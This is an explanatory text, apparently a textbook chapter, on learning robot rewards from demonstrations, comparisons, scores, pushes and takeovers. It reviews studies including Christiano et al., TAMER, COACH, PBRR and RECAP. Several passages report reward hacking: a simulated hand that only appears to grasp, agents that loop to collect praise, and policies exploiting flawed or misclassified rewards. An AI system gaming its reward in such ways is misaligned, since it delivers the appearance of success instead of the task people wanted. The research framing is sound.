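This labels the robot's real successes as failures too, but the classifier can still score them above real failures, provided that training stops it from memorising the success photographs. Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of success photographs and robot images, and the robot's successes look just like the photographs. If a fraction q of the robot's images show an open drawer, an ideal classifier gives an open drawer a score of 1/(1 + q). That score is 0.91 when 10% of the robot's images show success and 0.5 when all of them do, while a shut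 drawer scores close to 0 throughout.

### How well this works on real robots

Adversarial methods long needed thousands of attempts, too many for most physical robots. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, cut this to about 100 to 150 in the main tasks below. Their system, MPAIL2, received camera images and joint readings from 10 to 15 demonstrations, but no actions, rewards or pretrained models. It learns a reward that is high for transitions in the demonstrations and low for those in the robot's own experience. It also learns to predict the results of its actions, and before each move it compares many plans by the rewards it predicts for them.

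The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs. "Best" is the rate for the best saved version of the policy, and "last" is the rate for the version at the end of training. The cloning method, Diffusion Policy, also received the demonstrators' actions.

| Task | Demonstrations | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | Cloning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a block | 10 | 100% | 62% | 94% |
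| Pick up and place a block | 10 | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 15 | 55% | 35% | 34% |

Early in training, when the robot missed a grasp, it carried on with the rest of the motion, as the cloned policy did. After about ten minutes of practice, it had learned to try the grasp again, which the demonstrations had not shown.

The gap between the best and last policies is a serious weakness, however. Han and colleagues chose the best policy afterwards by testing saved versions, which requires someone to judge success and makes the figures somewhat optimistic. The last policy did much worse than cloning at pushing the block and about as well with the mug. The reward keeps changing during training, and a good policy can get worse.

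Han and colleagues also compared MPAIL2 with reinforcement learning that used the demonstrations plus a hand-designed or classifier-based reward. With the same amount of practice, that method never succeeded on the real robots. It reached about 60% success on a simulated version of the pushing task when it received exact positions instead of images, so its failures on the real robots do not show that its rewards were bad. Learning efficiently from images seems to have been the larger obstacle. MPAIL2 also depended on learning efficiently from images. Its best success rate fell to 64% on the first task and 16% on the second without planning, and to zero without both planning and the predictive model.

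After learning to push a block in one direction, the robot learned to push it in the opposite direction with 90% success in about 20 minutes, compared with 88% after 50 minutes when trained from scratch. The system kept updating its reward while learning the new direction, so the result is little evidence of whether a fixed reward would transfer.

In another test, the robot learned to push the block from video alone, with a best success rate of 63%, but the videos showed the same robot doing the task rather than a person. All the experiments used a single arm at a table and low-resolution images, and someone had to put the objects back after every attempt.

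## How is a reward learned from human comparisons?

People who cannot steer a robot arm well enough to demonstrate a task can often still tell which of two attempts went better. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people struggle both to demonstrate motions for arms with many joints and to give a motion a numerical score. Comparing two motions requires neither. A program fits a reward function to the person's choices, and the robot trains on it.

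### The procedure

Early work on learning from comparisons dealt with small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up by using neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and most later work builds on their method. Three processes run side by side:

1. The robot practises, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy on the rewards that the reward model predicts.
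2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the robot's attempts and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or skips the pair.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the choices so far.

At first, the arm in front of the cabinet flails, and the person might prefer a clip in which the gripper drifts towards the middle handle. Once the arm reliably reaches the handle, the clips differ in whether it pulls, so the reward model starts to learn about pulling from the person's choices. This resembles Skinner's shaping more than a fixed bonus does, because the person's standard rises as the robot improves.

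### From choices to rewards

Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards in clip A, without discounting. The reward model predicts the person's choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The predicted chance that a person prefers one clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' returns, as with Elo ratings in chess. If the predicted returns are 3 and 2, the first clip should be preferred with probability 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4) = 73%.

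The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, the same loss that T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations. If the person called the clips equal, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible choices. Answers that the model gave a low probability change it more. If the person picks the clip with return 3, training widens the gap between the two returns, with a gradient of size 0.27 (1 minus the predicted probability). If they pick the other clip, training narrows the gap, with a gradient of size 0.73.

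The person compares whole clips and doesn't mark which moments were good. The model learns this from many comparisons, because it has to give similar moments similar rewards in every clip. If the person keeps preferring clips with the gripper on the handle, whatever else they show, training raises the reward for that state.

People also make mistakes. If one clip's return is 10 points higher, the formula gives the other clip a probability of about 0.00005 of being preferred, and choosing it by mistake produces a loss of about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss to about 3.

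Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, because it changes both totals equally. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which reaching the goal ends the episode. A reward of −1 per step makes the robot hurry to the goal and +1 makes it stay away, yet both predict the same choices between clips. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by giving all episodes a fixed length.

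### What the first experiments found

Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks and asked people for 700 comparisons per task. Each answer took three to five seconds, so 700 took less than an hour. The resulting policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. In a test with simulated answers, policies trained with 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way.

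Human comparisons can also train behaviours that have no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour. Seven Atari games were harder: with 5,500 human comparisons per game, most agents learned a good deal, but the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

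This is good evidence that the method can work, but each task had only one training run with human answers. The researchers, rather than the hired contractors, judged two of the eight robot tasks and all the new behaviours.

When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly. In the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact numerical scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.

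People can only compare what the clips show. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks because viewers cannot see those forces. Someone comparing videos of the drawer can't see how hard the arm strains the handle either. In one case, a simulated hand learned only to look as if it were grasping an object.

### Asking fewer questions

One choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, so it helps to choose the pairs well. Sadigh and colleagues choose the pair guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards, whichever clip the person prefers. Suppose 1,000 ways of weighting drawer opening against bumps are equally plausible. If 900 favour clip A and 100 favour clip B, the answer may rule out only 100, whereas with an even split it always rules out 500. In simulated driving, this approach found the desired reward faster than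 methods without pair selection.

Because people make mistakes, the program lowers the weight of candidates that don't match an answer instead of deleting them. As a result, a useless question can get the best possible score on the removal measure. If the two clips are identical, every candidate predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so every candidate loses half its weight and the program learns nothing about which candidate is right.

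Information gain fixes this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain in the answer if the reward were already known. For identical clips, that is one bit minus one bit, or zero. In tests with simulated answers, *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) found that questions chosen this way led to fewer wrong answers and faster learning than the earlier method, volume removal. Letting people say that two clips were about equal reduced errors further.

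The person has to wait while the computer finds the best question. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) therefore generates several questions at once, which must be chosen carefully so that they don't all cover the same thing. For neural networks, Christiano and colleagues used a cruder method, training three reward models and showing people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

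A few demonstrations can also narrow down the reward before people make any comparisons. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combined the two in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* because good demonstrations are hard to obtain and learning from comparisons alone is slow.

PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021, reuses the robot's old experience, which the learning algorithms in the 2017 experiments discarded after training on it. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recomputes the reward for every stored step and trains on those steps again. For example, if new answers teach the model that touching the top drawer is bad, the robot can learn to avoid it from old recordings, without any new practice. PEBBLE also begins with a period in which the robot seeks out unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show clearly different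 behaviour instead of small, similar twitches.

Another way to ask fewer questions is to reuse answers from earlier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained a reward model on comparisons from many tasks so that it could adapt to a new one after a few answers. For instance, a model that has learned about doors and cupboards might need only a few comparisons to learn about drawers. The benefit presumably depends on how similar the tasks are.

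Language models can also answer the questions, as *MAPL* (2026) does for walking robots, and Liang and colleagues describe methods that use vision-language models.

### Drawing the reward as a curve

Reward sketching collects more information from each recording. Cabi and colleagues (2019) had people watch a video of a robot and draw a curve showing how close the robot was to finishing at each moment. For the drawer, the curve might climb as the gripper nears the handle, drop when it slips off and reach the top when the drawer is open. The program then trains a reward model to give higher rewards to frames where the curve is clearly higher. The model can then assign rewards to recordings that nobody has sketched.

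A video of 100 frames contains 4,950 pairs of frames, so one progress curve can supply thousands of comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because if the person misjudges one moment, every pair that includes it may be wrong. The curve also leaves out qualities other than progress, such as how gently the arm pulls.

### What does a choice express?

The method so far assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Researchers call this the partial return model. Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people instead judge how close the behaviour was to the best possible, which they measure by regret:

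regret = V\*(first state) − [reward in the clip + V\*(last state)]

V\* is the return from a state under the best policy, so in a deterministic environment, regret is the return the robot lost during the clip by acting suboptimally. The probability of choosing A then depends on B's regret minus A's.

Suppose each step gives a reward of -1 until the drawer is open, and the arm starts 10 steps from opening it. The arm takes two steps towards the handle in clip A and two steps away from it in clip B.

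| | Clip A | Clip B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the last state | −8 | −12 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |
| Chance of being chosen, by partial return | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of being chosen, by regret | 98% | 2% |

The two models can also predict opposite preferences for the same pair of clips. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher reward so far, but the second has less regret.

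To see which model better fits real choices, researchers taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid, then collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

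The difference mattered more for the rewards learned from these choices. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than partial return, though both always did with about 180 or more. If anything, the comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help it. Still, people who have just learned the rules of a small grid can judge good play more easily than someone watching an unfamiliar robot.

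*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual method works so well even if people choose by regret. In that case, the program learns the advantage of each action, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), instead of its reward. The advantage is the task reward plus potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential, so it preserves the best policy and gives the learner a great deal of guidance.

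Errors in the learned advantages can undo this. In the example above, a step towards the handle has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, so going back and forth loses 2 each time. If the model overestimates both by 1.5, the loop gains 1, and the best policy is to repeat it forever. Comparisons between clips of equal length will not reveal this constant error. Knox and colleagues recommend taking the action with the highest learned advantage, which avoids the problem and needs no further reinforcement learning.

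Marklund and Van Roy show in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) that assuming people choose by regret when they actually choose by partial return can produce a reward that conflicts with what they want. They propose modelling choices by the reward in the clip plus the expected reward afterwards. Partial return is the special case where the expected later reward is zero. Their model also differs from regret when clips start in different places. If two arms move straight towards the handle, one from 10 steps away and one from 3, both clips have zero regret, but at −1 per step their expected totals are −10 and −3.

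All these alternatives require the viewer to do more than add up visible rewards. The regret model assumes that people know what the best behaviour would have been. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people need only understand how the robot tends to continue under its current policy, which they can partly learn from the clips.

People's choices also depend on how the question is worded. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked one group which path they preferred, another which had "better immediate outcomes" and a third which reflected "better decision-making". Asking about immediate outcomes shifted choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect on how well the regret model fitted, though each group had only nine people. Teaching people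 to calculate partial return or regret had a stronger effect in the game they trained on, but only the partial return training carried over to a new game. Engineers should therefore at least match the question to the model used to interpret the answers.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Learning a reward from nothing ignores what engineers already know. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead keep the hand-written proxy reward and learn a correction g, which the program adds to it. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), also needs a reference policy, such as an older controller, which can be mediocre. It works as follows:

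1. Train a policy on the proxy reward plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Pair its trajectories with trajectories from the reference policy, and ask which of each pair is better.
3. Fit the correction to all the choices so far, and repeat.

Pairing clips with the reference policy's makes the questions informative. The flawed drawer reward counts only outward movement, so twenty pulls score 200 points while the reference policy's plain opening scores 30. A person will prefer the plain opening, which exposes the flaw immediately. Comparing two clips of repeated pulling would reveal little.

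More than one correction would fit that choice. The program could subtract a point for each centimetre of inward movement, which brings the score for pumping down to 0. Or it could add 180 points for the plain opening, bringing its score up to 210, but then an arm that pumps 22 times would still score higher. PBRR therefore adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. One discourages any correction to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. For pairs that it ranks wrongly, the other discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one. Both penalties fade over time, in case the proxy's fault is that it rewards good behaviour too little.

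Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks from Pan and colleagues' work on reward hacking, and on a grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. The baselines included:

- learning a reward from scratch, as Christiano and colleagues did
- learning a correction with the ordinary loss, from pairs about which the model is uncertain
- training on the proxy while staying close to the reference policy, without any comparisons

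After two rounds of correction, PBRR beat every baseline on three of the four tasks and tied with learning from scratch on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline on all four tasks and scored higher than the reference policy on each. Replacing the new loss with the ordinary one made PBRR less stable and lowered its scores on all four tasks.

These results are averages of only three runs, and a program that knew the true reward made the choices. People would find it harder to compare whole trajectories, which last up to 5,760 steps in the insulin task. Longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse on that task, so the reward probably still had exploitable flaws. None of the tasks involved a robot arm, although Cao and colleagues (2025) reported that a similar correction, used with the ordinary loss, helped on robotic manipulation.

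### Comparing real robots on several criteria

On a long task, it can be hard to choose which of two attempts was better overall. For example, one robot might pick up a piece of toast with its gripper fingers, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name criteria in their own words, such as "speed" or "hygiene", and choose a winner on each. For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of videos and used 41 different labels for their criteria. Each judgement took a little over half as long as a single overall choice, because people made several judgements after watching a pair of videos once.

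A single reward model, built on a vision-language model and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, scores a video on a written criterion. The policy learns to imitate every recorded attempt, good or bad, with that attempt's scores written into its instructions, rather than maximising the scores by trial and error. At test time, the user asks for high scores. Torne and colleagues gave each method 20 attempts per task on a real Franka arm. The table shows average success rates.

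| Task | Imitating successes | One overall preference | Several criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the chosen bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The cube task favours the new method because it tests whether the user can redirect a finished policy to a different bowl, which a single overall score does not allow. Without the cube task, the averages are 40%, 39% and 73%, so the new method still has a large advantage. The overall-preference method received about as many judgements as the new one on three of the tasks, so extra data does not explain the gap there.

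The simulated results suggest that how the policy uses the scores matters at least as much as the number of criteria. On a task of placing two objects in order, the new method succeeded 84% of the time and the single-preference method 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. But when Torne and colleagues averaged the criteria into one score and used it to decide how strongly to imitate each attempt, the success rate fell to 18%.

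Keeping the criteria separate helped more when the task was to place a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. When asked to place the nut quickly on the right peg, the single-preference method took 392 steps. The policy that kept the criteria separate took about 253, combining the speed of the fast left-peg demonstrations with the target of the right-peg ones.

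## What can a robot learn from scores, pushes and takeovers?

People usually compare a robot's attempts after it has finished them. Someone standing next to the robot can also react while it works by pressing a button for "good" or "bad", pushing the arm onto a better path, or taking over the controls. These reactions come early enough to change the current attempt, but they are hard to interpret. A button press doesn't identify the action it refers to, and a push often changes more than the person intended.

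### Learning to predict approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method that learns to predict a trainer's approval. The trainer watches the learner and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. At each step, the program does two things:

1. If the trainer has just given a score, the program moves its prediction for the recent action towards that score. If there is no score, it changes nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.
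2. It takes the action with the highest predicted score in the new state.

The program doesn't need to try random actions, because if the trainer keeps disapproving of one action, that action's predicted score eventually falls below another's and the program switches.

TAMER considers only the next score, equivalent to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because the trainer has already thought ahead. For example, a person who sees the arm back away from the middle handle to get around an open top drawer can approve at once because they know where the move leads. The score directly labels the action as good or bad, so the program does not have to trace a late reward back to the actions that caused it.

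A robot learning from a person's scores has to allow for that person's reaction time. In the Mountain Car task, the learner acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that a key press referred to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If the press comes at the end of a step, that step gets none of the credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris with TAMER, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. A comparable method without a trainer needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Most TAMER trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Human scores therefore helped the agents learn quickly, but the agents never played as well as those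 trained with these other methods. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), a version for more complex inputs, nine people each trained an agent to play a bowling video game. After 15 minutes, every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score.

### Why praise can create loops

TAMER's short horizon also protects it from human trainers' tendency to reward more than they punish. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked back at 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly positive reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines per game.

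Steady praise can have the same effect as a per-step reward for gripping the drawer's handle. If the trainer keeps approving while the arm moves near the handle, a learner that adds up future scores may get a higher total by leaving the drawer shut, because opening it ends both the episode and the praise.

Knox and Stone used a reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise each of the reward models learned from 19 Mountain Car trainers, with different discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. But the trainers had taught a short-sighted learner, and might have scored a far-sighted one differently.

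In a second experiment, new trainers therefore taught an agent that already used the discount factor being tested to reach a goal in a 30-cell maze. Success again fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained a loop of moves whose rewards added up to more than zero. Some trainers adapted to the agent. Most of those with γ at 0.99 or above gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked.

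A short horizon avoids the loops, but the trainer then has to teach every move, because the agent learns which actions people like and not what the goal is. Knox and Stone found another solution. They sent the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and let it treat everything as one endless task, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise. With 107 trainers, success was similar for every γ below 1.

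The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the task. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

This result may be hard to repeat on a robot. The program could recompute the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. A version that mostly updated cells near the agent, as learners in large tasks usually must, did much worse, apparently because praise made places the agent had visited look better than places it had never seen.

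### Scores as judgements of improvement

TAMER assumes that a given action in a given situation deserves the same score throughout training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog. Online participants had to train it to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every group saw the same tolerable route, which avoided the forbidden cells but took a detour.

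People scored the first step of this route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was 9.8 among those who had seen bad behaviour beforehand, −18.3 among those who had seen tolerable behaviour, and −10.8 among those who had seen good behaviour. On average, people scored the step positively only when it improved on what they had seen before. This is one step in a toy task, and individual scores varied widely, but the difference in sign is a problem for any method that assumes a step's score is fixed.

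MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model a score as the advantage of an action under the robot's current policy π:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Suppose the gripper is on the handle, and letting go is worth 0, a weak tug 0.4 and a firm pull 1. If the arm nearly always lets go, V is about 0 and a weak tug should get a score of 0.4. Once the arm nearly always pulls firmly, V is about 1, so the same tug should get −0.6. A firm pull should then get about 0, because the trainer now expects it.

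Their method, COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans), does not learn a reward function at all. It uses each score to adjust the policy's parameters directly:

change in parameters = α × score × ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and α sets the step size. So praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. If the scores equal the advantage on average, this update is a standard policy-gradient method, which converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

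MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action from camera images every 33 milliseconds. One of them trained it in five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including following a ball and going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages. In the back-and-forth task, it drifted off course because it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. In the other task, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach, but TAMER cannot apply a score to a long series of past actions.

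MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to the way TAMER treats feedback as a score to predict. Suppose a burst of approval has raised the predicted score for staying still to 5, and the prediction for moving forward is 3. If the trainer then approves of staying still with a single press worth 1, the prediction for staying still falls because the score was lower than predicted. If it falls below 3, the praise has caused the robot to move forward instead. They reproduced this failure on the robot. COACH avoids it because any praise strengthens the praised action.

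The explanation is convincing, but the comparison is biased towards COACH because the trainer helped invent it and used the training strategies it was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learn from raw pixels in the video game Minecraft.

### Learning from a push

A push contains more information than a score because it has a direction. Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. They give way, then return to their planned path when the person lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treats a push as evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong.

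They assume that the reward for a path is a weighted sum of known features Φ, such as its height above the table, and that only the weights θ are uncertain. The method works as follows:

1. The arm plans the path with the highest reward under its current weights and starts to follow it.
2. When the person pushes, the program bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed. It takes the bent path to be the one the person wants.
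3. It changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two paths: new θ = old θ + α × [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)].
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

Suppose the arm approaches the middle drawer from too high up, and a push lowers the path's mean height from 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a step size α of 0.5, the weight on height changes by 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.1. (Bajcsy and colleagues add up each feature along the path instead of averaging it, which only changes the scale of α.) This change shifts the arm toward lower paths in general, including in places where nobody pushed it.

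Ten people tested this on a real arm carrying a cup. They had to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry the cup closer to the table or avoid passing over a laptop. With the learning arm, they used less force, spent less time pushing and got paths closer to the desired one than with an arm that gave way but didn't learn. They also rated the learning arm much higher for understanding what they wanted (5.1 against 1.7 on a seven-point scale), but no easier to predict. The test was fairly easy for the method, since each task had a single wrong weight and the features that mattered were already built into the program.

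With several features, the program also learns from accidents. Suppose the downward push also moves the arm slightly closer to the cabinet:

| Feature | Planned path | Bent path | Weight change, all features | Weight change, largest only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean height | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Mean distance from the cabinet | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0 |

The original rule teaches the arm to stay closer to the cabinet, which the user did not intend. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, proposed putting all features on the same scale and updating only the one that changed most. In a simulation where the user tended to accidentally pull the cup towards themselves, this reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

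A study with 12 people gave mixed results. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, the new rule learned better weights. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle better but learned the height less accurately. The rule didn't significantly reduce the time or force people needed in either case. It also fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one, because the program then learns only from the accidental change.

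Both rules treat each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead considers how pushes relate, which could help when a later push undoes the side effect of an earlier one. But none of these rules can attribute a push to an unlisted feature. If someone pushes the arm to reduce strain on the drawer's handle and no feature measures strain, the program will attribute the push to whichever listed features happened to change.

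### Taking over the controls

In a takeover, a person steers the robot for a few seconds and then hands back control. This gives the robot a short demonstration of what to do in the kind of situation it handles badly.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present HIL-SERL, a system built around such takeovers. For each task, they first train a classifier on camera images of successes and failures, and its output is the robot's only task reward. They also record 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises while a person watches and takes over when it gets stuck.

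The program stores demonstrations and the robot's practice separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. Takeovers go into both stores, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice store. A takeover thus adds training data without changing the reward. It helps the robot reach rewarded states that it might not find alone, and finding those states is the main difficulty with sparse rewards. As the robot improves, the person intervenes less.

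The tasks included inserting a memory module into a motherboard, assembling a shelf, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robot, but fitting a timing belt with two arms took about 6 hours. The robots achieved success rates at or near 100%, about twice the average for policies that imitated a similar amount of human data, and finished 1.8 times as fast. This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can be practical on physical robots.

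It requires a person's attention throughout training, and a new classifier and policy for each task. Liang and colleagues warn that the classifier may also accept failures as successes if they are unlike its negative examples. A supervisor who notices the robot collecting reward for a false success can stop and add examples, but a robot practising alone would keep exploiting the error.

RECAP, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, applies similar feedback to a large general-purpose robot policy. It produced π\*0.6, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. People label each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct mistakes. A value function learns from the labels to predict how many steps remain before success, with a large penalty for failure.

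The program then checks whether each stretch of behaviour went better than expected. Suppose the value function predicts 50 more steps when the gripper is near the handle, and 30 more steps ten steps later. With a reward of −1 per step, the advantage is −10 − 30 + 50 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. The program labels those actions "positive" if the advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, except that it always labels human corrections "positive". The policy learns to imitate all the data with these labels attached, and at run time the program gives it the "positive" label.

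Physical Intelligence tested π\*0.6 on making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. In a separate test, the robot had to fold T-shirts with the collar facing up. Two rounds of 600 attempts each, with outcome labels but no corrections, raised its success rate to 97%. So a robot that already succeeds sometimes does not always need corrections. When people do correct the robot, RECAP always labels their actions as positive, so the robot learns to imitate even clumsy takeovers.

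### Reading all feedback as a choice

A robot that receives several kinds of feedback needs a way to combine them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating each piece of feedback as a choice among options, where every option stands for some robot behaviour:

| Feedback | Options | What the choice stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two clips | The chosen clip |
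| Demonstration | Every trajectory the robot could follow | The trajectory shown |
| Push | Every possible push, including none | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it | Stopping now or carrying on |
| Score | "Good" or "bad" | What the robot just did, or what the person had expected of it |

The person is more likely to choose an option if its behaviour has a higher reward:

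P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

The sum is over all the options, R(c) is the expected reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. With two clips and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry formula, and with all possible trajectories it is the maximum-entropy model. To combine different kinds of feedback, the program multiplies their probabilities under each candidate reward.

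The strength of the evidence from an off-switch press depends on β, which sets how reliable the person is assumed to be. Suppose someone switches off the arm as it moves towards an open top drawer. Stopping is worth 0 under both of two candidate rewards, while carrying on is worth −3 under the first and 3 under the second. With β = 1, the person would press the switch with probability 0.95 under the first reward and 0.05 under the second, so the press favours the first by about 20 to 1. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43, and the press favours the first by only 1.35 to 1.

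Jeon and colleagues also apply the formula to a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give. If someone could have nudged the arm but switched it off instead, they probably thought a nudge would not solve the problem.

Learning from scores, pushes and takeovers assumes that the program has correct information about which options the person considered, what each one stands for and how reliable the person is. It also assumes that people understand what the robot will do, though they may not. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) adds that the approach needs prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind, a practical constraint when people teach a robot by pushing it.

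A program can draw the wrong conclusion from a sincere correction if it is wrong about which corrections the person could have made. Suppose a person sits to the right of the robot's arm and can only push it to the left. If the program assumes they could have pushed in any direction, it will conclude that they prefer left to up, down or backwards, when they may only have wanted the arm away from the top drawer.

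## Why can a reward fit the feedback and still train the wrong behaviour?

Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 behaviours, whose true values range evenly from 0 to 1. A reward model scores 999 of them exactly but gives 1.1 to a useless one with a true value of 0. The model's mean error is about 0.001, and its scores correlate with the true values at 0.99. A robot that maximises the model's score will still choose the useless behaviour every time.

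An underestimate would have done little harm. If the model had scored the best behaviour at 0, the robot would have chosen the second best, whose true reward is 0.999. Overestimates matter far more than underestimates because the robot picks the behaviour with the highest score.

### How accurate would the model have to be?

The mean error depends on how often each behaviour occurs in the data. If a behaviour makes up a share p of the data and the mean error is ε, the error on that behaviour can be as high as ε/p.

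The same reasoning puts a limit on the damage. The robot picks the behaviour with the highest score, so its loss compared with the best behaviour is at most the sum of the model's errors on those two. If every behaviour makes up at least a share p of the data, these two errors together cannot exceed ε/p:

loss from maximising ≤ ε / p

In the example, ε is 0.0011 and p is 0.001, so the loss could be as high as 1.1, and it is actually 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the mean error would have to be below 0.0001. Ten choices among four options allow about a million sequences, and the mean error would then have to be below about one ten-millionth. If the data leave out a behaviour entirely, no level of accuracy on the data guarantees a low loss.

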